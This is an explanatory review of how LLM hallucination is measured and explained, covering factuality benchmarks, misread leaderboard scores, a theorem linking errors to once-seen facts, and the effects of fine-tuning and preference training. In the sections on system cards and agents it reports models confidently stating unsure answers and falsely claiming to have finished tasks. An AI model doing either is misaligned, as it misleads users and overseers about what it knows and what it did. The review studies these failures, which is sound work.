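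TruthfulQA, from 2021, was the standard test for several years. Its 817 questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The main score is the share of truthful answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score by never answering. TruthfulQA therefore also reports the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. HaluEval followed in 2023. Most of its 35,000 examples pair a correct text with a hallucinated one that ChatGPT was instructed to write, and the tested model has to judge whether a text contains a hallucination.

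TruthfulQA and HaluEval are now mainly of historical interest. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been online for five years, and preference training has already reduced the errors it tests for, which are common misconceptions. HaluEval measures how well a model recognises the mistakes of a 2023 system, which is a different ability from avoiding mistakes in its own answers.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests models on obscure facts. A typical question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader, a language model, marks "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect because one of the names is wrong. It also marks a hedged answer as incorrect if the guess in it is wrong. Developers usually quote the share of correct answers. Most of the questions had drawn a wrong answer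 from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 while they were being written, so SimpleQA scores don't indicate how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions.

Some of the reference answers were also wrong, and OpenAI estimated from a sample that about 3% of the questions were faulty. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 of the original questions. They removed duplicates, corrected or dropped doubtful answers, and balanced the topics. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published test report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified right, the highest score in the comparison. The notes also cover ECLeKTic, a Google dataset of questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these wrong, the lowest share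 of the models compared.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests recall of specific facts from professional fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without a search tool. According to Jackson and colleagues, a language-model agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The leaderboard's three main measures are accuracy, the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right) and the net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

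In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Version 1.1 has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

The table shows four leading models on version 1.1. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures and could be off by a few points.

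| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives about ten times as many wrong answers. They tie only because the net score deducts one point per error. If it deducted three, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. When Argon gives a definite answer, it is right about 96% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. However, Fable 5.1 correctly answers 20 more questions in every hundred.

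These scores are much higher than those of a year earlier. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). But knowledge remains a weak point. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Claude Opus 5.5 got only 58% of the knowledge questions right and GPT-6 Astra only 50%.

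Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and for net score, but 15th for avoiding hallucination. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small knows few obscure facts, so it must have achieved that rate by almost never attempting a question it couldn't answer.

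Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a similar trade-off. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the error bars. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such cases are worse for users than errors the model can't detect, because the model had a reason to abstain and didn't.

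### Three misread scores

Several news reports have misstated AA-Omniscience results. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gave Carbon's rate as 4.2% and called it the lowest of any model with at least 45% accuracy. Artificial Analysis puts Carbon at 11%. The lowest rate among leading models is Argon's 4%, so the article probably gave Argon's figure for Carbon. Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions don't match 4.2% either, since that share is about 4.6% and at least 4.3% after allowing for rounding in the published figures. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

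A more common mistake is to read the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, and press reports paired this with a hallucination rate of 86%. If both were shares of the same total, they would add up to 143%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right:

$$0.86\times(1-0.57)\approx 0.37.$$

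GPT-5.5 therefore got 57 of every 100 questions right and 37 wrong, and it abstained or was partly right on the other 6. A user who saw only the 86% would think the model was nearly always wrong, though most of its answers were right.

Voss makes this mistake about another model, writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. The older leaderboard lists 22% as the hallucination rate of a version of Grok 4.20, so it must have answered a smaller share of all the questions wrong.

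### Long answers and conversations

A short question tests one fact at a time, but people often ask for pages of text. If 96% of a model's claims are right and the errors are independent, a text with 20 claims has a 44% chance of having no errors. Marking the whole text right or wrong would therefore fail nearly every long answer, even those with a single error.

FActScore, from 2023, was an early way to score the individual facts in a text. Models wrote short biographies, and a second model split each one into "atomic facts", such as a birthplace or a profession. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT scored 58%. This was a large advance on marking whole texts, but the score doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less or by sticking to safe statements. Wikipedia is also incomplete, so a model can lose marks for true details that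 Wikipedia lacks.

HalluHard, from 2026, applies the same idea to harder material, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. As The Decoder explains, a separate model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and a judge model looks up those sources to check whether they exist and support the claims. The main score is the average hallucination rate, so lower is better.

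Secondary reports conflict on whether web search helps, but the benchmark's results are clear: it does, for both models tested with and without it.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated less than Opus 4.5 without search but more with it. Among the other models, rates without search ranged from 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro to 80.1% for Kimi K2. These models are about a year old, so the ranking is out of date, but search has such a large effect that comparing a model with search to one without it would be meaningless.

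HalluHard rates are high partly because of what the test counts as a hallucination. A claim fails if it is false, if the cited source doesn't exist, or if the source exists but doesn't support the claim. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore counts as a hallucination. This is reasonable for a lawyer, who needs the cited case to exist, but it means the rates can't be compared with SimpleQA error rates.

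### Faithfulness to a supplied document

In these tests, the prompt contains the facts the model needs. The best-known test is run by Vectara, a company that builds search and question-answering systems for businesses. Models summarise documents, and a detector model checks each summary for statements that the document doesn't support. The main score is the share of summaries that contain such statements. Vectara has since replaced its first set of documents with a larger and more difficult one, because the original had become too easy for the leading models.

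Voss gives July 2026 rates of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures need some caution, given the errors above, but if they are right, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, stayed closer to its documents than GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from 2026. That would be plausible, since summarising faithfully depends more on adding nothing to the document than on knowing a lot. A strong model may add a true fact from memory, which this test counts as a hallucination.

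A safe one-sentence summary would also do well on such a test. Google's FACTS Grounding prevents this by checking whether a response does what the user asked before several judge models check it against the document. Google has since combined this benchmark with tests of recall, search and image questions in a single leaderboard. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time on the combined test. An average like this doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or misreads its documents, and the two problems need different training.

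Newer tests apply the same standard to whole pieces of work. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has 120 private legal tasks. Three judge models grade each document the tested model produces and check it against the source files. Work that meets every other criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is closer to how a client would judge the work than averaging over sentences, because one invented clause can make a contract useless.

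### Questions with no answer

Some benchmarks test abstention with questions that nobody could answer correctly. For SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, people read Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote more than 50,000 questions that look answerable from the text but aren't. A model has to tell these questions from answerable ones about the same paragraphs. HalluLens includes prompts about invented animals, medicines and businesses, and its main metric for these is how often a model describes the invented thing as if it were real. AbstentionBench, which Meta researchers released in 2025, draws on 20 datasets and includes questions that have unknown answers, rest on false premises or leave out necessary information.

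A model that always refuses would get full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 prevents this by mixing in answerable ones, and a careful tester will always report results on both kinds. Unanswerable questions are also only a partial substitute for hard ones. A model may learn to recognise the signs of a trick question, such as an odd name or a missing number, and still guess when an ordinary question, like the one about the botanist, goes beyond what it knows.

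Models working as agents can also hallucinate inputs, carrying on as if a missing file or message were there. Anthropic found in an automated audit that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to do this or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The same model abstains less on factual questions, so a developer can reduce one kind of hallucination without reducing another.

### Being right every time

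Many benchmarks count one attempt per question, so they don't measure consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests consistency with 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations.

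The researchers ran 18 models several times on each prompt. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five reached 100% when they needed only one success in four tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best on this measure, at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between occasional and consistent success.

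Repetition alone accounts for part of such a gap. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four attempts in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The result therefore reflects the practical effect of a 3% error rate more than a separate defect in the top models. The absolute numbers also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

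Humanity's First Exam tests little recall. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and the rest of the test includes arithmetic, common sense and following instructions. But its use of repeated runs would be useful for factual questions. A model that gives three different birthdays for Kalai is guessing, while one that gives the same wrong birthday three times has probably learned something false. A single run of AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA does not distinguish between these cases.

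### Faulty answers, faulty graders and leaks

Wrong reference answers matter most for the most cautious models. A model that knew the answers to half the questions and abstained on the rest would never hallucinate. But if 4% of the reference answers were wrong, the grader would mark it right on 48% of the questions and wrong on 2%, a hallucination rate of about 4%. Those are almost exactly Argon's figures. Argon surely makes some real mistakes, but a benchmark with even a few faulty references can't measure how many. The same faults hardly affect the results of a model that is wrong on 20% of questions.

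Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate on the original AA-Omniscience questions. A month later, on version 1.1, its accuracy was about the same but its hallucination rate was 4%. The drop is hard to explain. Corrections to the reference answers could account for all of it only if about one in ten of the original ones had been wrong. In that case GPT-6 Astra should also have improved noticeably, but its rate only fell from 51% to 50%. The new mix of questions, or a change in Argon itself, may have contributed more. Because rates can differ this much between versions, a hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the version of the test is given.

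Model graders add errors of their own. Grading a name or a date against a reference is fairly easy, and most mistakes come from partial or hedged answers. Grading a long answer is harder, because the grader must find the right source, read it correctly and decide whether it supports each claim. If the grader can't open a paywalled article, it may count a sound citation as a hallucination. It may also have learned the same false information as the model it grades.

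With 3,000 questions and a single run, a net score on AA-Omniscience has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance. Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Leaked questions can make models look more truthful than they are. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, so its answers may well be in the training data of every current model. A model that has memorised the answers will rarely need to guess on the test, but may still guess just as often on other questions. Keeping questions private reduces this risk, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. Artificial Analysis publishes a small sample of its questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 of its benchmark came out, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models and differed by only 0.2 points on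 average. Models were unlikely to have trained on the sample so soon after its release, so the close match shows that it is representative. If models later do better on the public questions than on the private ones, that will be good evidence of a leak.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

Three tests of the same two models from late 2025 give quite different results, which suggests that hallucination is not a single trait. If it were, different benchmarks would rank models in roughly the same way and by similar margins. The SimpleQA row uses the closed-rubric results from the *Nature* article, and the AA-Omniscience row uses the original questions.

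| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right minus wrong (higher is better) | 43 | 7 |
| AA-Omniscience, right minus wrong (higher is better) | 13 | 10 |
| HalluHard without search, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 62% | 60% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads by 36 points on SimpleQA and by 3 on AA-Omniscience, and it is slightly behind on HalluHard. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use the same scoring in this table, so the difference in its lead must come from the questions or the test conditions. SimpleQA leans towards general trivia of the kind found on Wikipedia, and AA-Omniscience towards professional knowledge, so Gemini 3 Pro may have learned more trivia. Its larger lead on SimpleQA may also come from leaked questions. HalluHard differs in more ways, since it requires models to write long answers and support them with citations.

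Two models are too few to estimate how closely these benchmarks agree in general, but the example shows how a developer could choose a benchmark to suit a claim. It is also a reason for caution when reading studies of training methods, many of which report results on only one or two tests.

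## The view that likelihood training makes errors on rare facts unavoidable

According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a model trained with the likelihood loss would still make things up even if its training text contained no false statements. This is the theoretical half of the article, separate from its argument about scoring.

Biographies usually give a date of death, so a model trained on them learns to continue "died on" with a date. For a botanist whose date of death was not in its training data, the model's expected loss is lowest if it spreads its probability over the plausible dates. An even spread over 365 days gives a loss of about 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 365), while giving every date a probability of zero would make the loss infinite if the text stated one. When the model generates text, it samples one of these dates, which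 is almost certainly wrong.

Proving that likelihood training must cause errors on rare facts is hard because some models never err. Kalai and colleagues mention one that always answers "I don't know" and one that recites random training documents. Both fit the overall distribution of text badly, so the proof has to link a model's errors to how well it fits that distribution.

### From writing statements to judging them

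The proof uses the language model to classify texts as valid or invalid. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training distribution $p$ assigns zero probability to errors. The model $\hat p$ generates an error with probability $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$.

The classification task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test items come from $p$ and are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it gets wrong, Theorem 1 states that

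$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\bigl|\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})\bigr|.$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts the classifier accepts. The model generates a text from this set with probability $\hat p(\mathcal{T})$, and the training distribution produces one with probability $p(\mathcal{T})$.

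The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

- It can accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.
- It can reject a valid text. If rejected texts have a total probability of $b$ in the training distribution, these mistakes make up $b/2$ of the test. The model also gives rejected texts a total probability of $b$, to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest, at least $b-\delta-|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, goes to errors.

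Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

For example, a model might generate statements about the birthdays of 100 people, all equally common in the training distribution. It has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days for each of the other 20 people. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. Each statement about an unfamiliar person has a probability of 0.01/365, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up 10% of the test. Both distributions give the accepted statements a total probability of 80%, so $\delta=0$. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of $2\times0.1-100/36{,}400$, or about 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

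### Why likelihood training keeps the calibration term small

The term $\delta$ measures a weak kind of calibration, because it compares the model with the training distribution at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has $\delta=0$.

To see why training makes $\delta$ small, multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The likelihood loss becomes

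$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)=\mathcal{L}(\hat p)-p(\mathcal{T})\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal{T})\bigr).$$

At $s=1$, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})$, and its size is $\delta$. If the model gives accepted texts a probability of 70% and the training distribution gives them 80%, raising $s$ slightly lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore reaches a minimum of the loss only when $\delta$ is zero.

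### Facts that appear exactly once

Theorem 1 only matters when the classifier does badly, which it must do on arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast such facts with ones like 2.345754 < 8.754, which a model can work out from a rule.

If the answer to a question about an arbitrary fact never appears in the training data, the trained model can't depend on that answer, so the answer might as well have been picked at random after training. No classifier can do better than a coin toss on that question, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half and doubling it gives 1. The model's error rate is therefore at least roughly the probability that a question's answer is missing from the training data.

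Alan Turing found a way to estimate, from the training data, the chance that the next example will contain a new fact. If we remove one example at random, the remaining ones lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of that chance.

Theorem 3 combines these steps. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

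The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions, divided by the number of training examples $N$. $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 if they all ask for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

According to the *Nature* article, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the correction terms, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million, even with $\delta=0$.

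The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the data gives Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The theorem holds even for a model that memorises everything it has seen, because the unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The singleton rate only indicates how common such people are. Real models often fail to retain a fact from a single mention, so they make additional errors on those facts.

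The bound can't be much higher in this setting, because the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a method that nearly reaches it. The resulting model recalls every answer in its training data, abstains on other questions at the same rate as in the data, and otherwise guesses uniformly at random. It has $\delta=0$ and an error rate of about $\mathrm{sr}$.

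Many real facts are only partly arbitrary. A model may narrow down the botanist's year of death from when he worked, which is why a guess of 1874 could have a 30% chance of being right. An earlier version of the theorem, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, assumed that all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no chance of a correct guess. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption for a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If a model's guesses within the frontier are true with an average probability of $\gamma$, its ratio of true to false guesses is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For the botanist, that is three true guesses for every seven false ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more once-seen facts consistently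 led to more correct proposals. Guessing beyond the data can therefore be useful as well as harmful when the facts follow some pattern.

### Experiments that vary how often facts appear

According to the *Nature* article, follow-up work largely supports the relation between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. As part of that work, Miao and Kearns controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose. Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, this is consistent with hallucination rising more slowly than the share of facts seen only once.

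They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, and hallucination was again lower when fewer facts appeared only once. The theorem implies that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less, so they also deliberately disturbed the models' calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In the smallest model, T5-Small, this cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with little change in how accurately the model recalled facts when prompted.

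The effect was weaker in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating biographies early in training cut their hallucination by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased it. A model could also make fewer false statements when it writes freely because it keeps reproducing the repeated biographies, not because it has learned more facts. Miao and Kearns warn that their method could bias models towards the repeated facts. The experiments support the direction of the relation, but they involve small models and artificial data.

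### Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning also uses the likelihood loss, often on facts the model did not learn in pretraining. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that such training can make a model make errors on facts it used to know. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as hallucination first falling, then rising.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their main model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall beforehand. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question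 format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They found two ways to prevent most of the accuracy loss. Updating only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. The other method, self-distillation, saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts and uses that copy, rather than a stronger model, as a reference. It adds a penalty to the likelihood loss when the model's predictions drift from the copy's. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. On Alpaca, a public set of instruction-following examples, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

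Kaplan and colleagues argue that the forgetting happens because similar names interfere with each other. They taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by at most 4 with a million identifiers. If the cause were the model running out of capacity, or fine-tuning teaching it to answer regardless of what it knows, both sets should have done similar damage. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the damage grew steadily as the names became more similar to those of real cities.

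This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a habit of answering as a cause of other hallucinations, because all the test questions concerned facts the model had known. The earlier finding that a model's wrong answers mirror the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data was about questions the model had never been able to answer. Fine-tuning may well damage old knowledge through interference and also teach the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

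*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that hallucination increased when all the training examples of one type of knowledge were new, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. After such training, models paid less attention to the name in the question. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training largely corrected this.

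Kaplan and colleagues conclude that these errors are "not an inevitable cost" of learning facts, and their results support that. Their conclusion doesn't conflict with the theorem, which is about answers missing from the training data and doesn't imply that a model will forget what it has learned.

### Models that abstain

Hallucination can't be inevitable for every language model, since a model could abstain on every question. Theorem 1 allows for this through $\delta$. Suppose the training text answers 80% of birthday questions and abstains on 20%. A model that always abstains gives abstentions a probability of 100% instead of 20%, so $\delta=0.8$. This is large enough that the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. But the likelihood loss would not produce this model, because it fits the training text very badly.

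Adding more abstentions to the training text helps less than one might expect. The model copies how often the writers abstained, but they did so when they didn't know the answer, which is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

"Calibrated" also has an unusual meaning in the theorem. A model is calibrated if it generates likely and unlikely texts in about the same proportions as the training distribution. A model that answers "1874, but I'm only 30% sure" can be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense and still have a large $\delta$, because few people write that way. The *Nature* article acknowledges that a model aligned to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The result therefore applies to pretrained models, and later training can reduce their errors by moving them away from the training distribution.

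*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes a broader claim, that hallucination is theoretically inevitable, and adds that false statements in the training data keep the risk above zero even with unlimited data. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) is more precise about what such proofs require. If a computer program has to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently expressive language, it must get at least one wrong. If it may abstain, it can avoid all errors, but there are limits on how many questions it can be guaranteed to answer. Theorems on breadth of generation describe a similar trade-off between errors and variety. Proving that a program must get at least one answer wrong doesn't establish how often it will be wrong, so the result has little practical importance for questions about rare facts such as birthdays.

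### Invented references

Models often invent references to publications, which is harder to explain by the rarity of facts. Few references are likely to appear only once in the training data, because authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and other papers cite them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up.

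The *Nature* article replies that the singleton rate only sets a minimum, and that other causes can add errors. For example, a model may represent the facts poorly, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Theorem 1 also covers this case, because it applies whatever makes the classifier fail. The article illustrates this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so it makes the same prediction for each, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

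It is also unclear whether publications are mentioned often. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, collected 1.92 million papers and found that 37% had no more than two citations. Papers with few citations hardly appeared in two open training datasets. The researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers. The error rate was over 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. This difference is too large to ignore, although the error rate includes missing authors as well as invented ones, and the prompt discouraged abstention by asking only for names.

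Other studies mostly support a link between rarity and hallucination. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. By contrast, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. But that study counted how often each concept appeared in its test dataset, which may differ greatly from how often it appears in training data.

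Rarity may also affect recall more than storage. Zhong and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions about who wrote rarely cited papers, and concluded that most failures came from failing to retrieve the names, not from lacking them. Such questions can overstate knowledge, since a model may find the answer by elimination. Still, if the conclusion is right, many of these errors are avoidable, because the theorem's minimum applies only to information the training data never supplied.

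### Frequent patterns that override the right answer

A model may also have all the information it needs and still follow a more common pattern. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, give an example in which Llama 3 had to decode a word by shifting each letter back by one. It correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield", a more probable word than "infidel".

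The same model counted repeated letters correctly only 11.5% of the time and tended to answer with multiples of ten. Adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge raised its accuracy to 49.2%. Fine-tuning a single layer raised it to 72.3%, even though none of the test answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model must already have had much of the information it needed.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about facts in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. Most of the description fits both people, but one detail rules out one of them. Eight versions of current models chose the wrong name between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time.

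The researchers also asked about the deciding facts in two separate questions. With little thinking time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of the original questions, and in 61% of those cases it answered both separate questions correctly. Every model version answered both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight versions made no errors. Missing knowledge therefore explains only a small part of these failures.

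The evidence that frequent patterns cause these errors is weaker. Hu, Tong and colleagues theorize that a common association from pretraining overrides the detail in the question. If models simply tended to produce famous names, they should err more often when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but all eight versions erred less often in those cases. The researchers suggest that specific associations matter instead, such as the link between a person and an award. They could not count those associations in the models' training data, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

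Tests that force a model to choose between two scientists are also weak evidence of how often models invent answers when they have never seen the relevant fact. Better prompts or further training can help a model use what it has learned, but they can't supply a fact that the training data never contained.

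## The view that preference training adds unwarranted confidence

If a botanist's date of death wasn't in the training data, a pretrained model spreads its probability over many plausible years. According to a common view, preference training then concentrates that probability on one plainly stated answer, although the model has learned nothing more about the botanist. The answer is no more likely to be right, but it sounds more certain and the model gives it a higher probability.

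### Why confident answers win comparisons

A rater needs several minutes to check a date but can see at once whether an answer is fluent and detailed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) presents the hypothesis that people more readily judge a statement true when it sounds confident. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain one naming Canberra. Training a model on that choice with a preference loss makes the false answer more probable relative to the true one.

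*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that raters mainly dislike doubt. In the preference datasets it examined, raters slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones but were biased against hedges. "1874" therefore tends to beat "possibly 1874", and a model trained on many such comparisons learns to leave out the hedge. Models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while pretrained and instruction-tuned models did the opposite.

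Reward models have a similar bias toward confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

To correct this bias, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Llama 3 8B trained with this reward model had a calibration error of 0.12 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.17 when trained with the ordinary one. Accuracy was about the same.

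### Calibration before and after post-training

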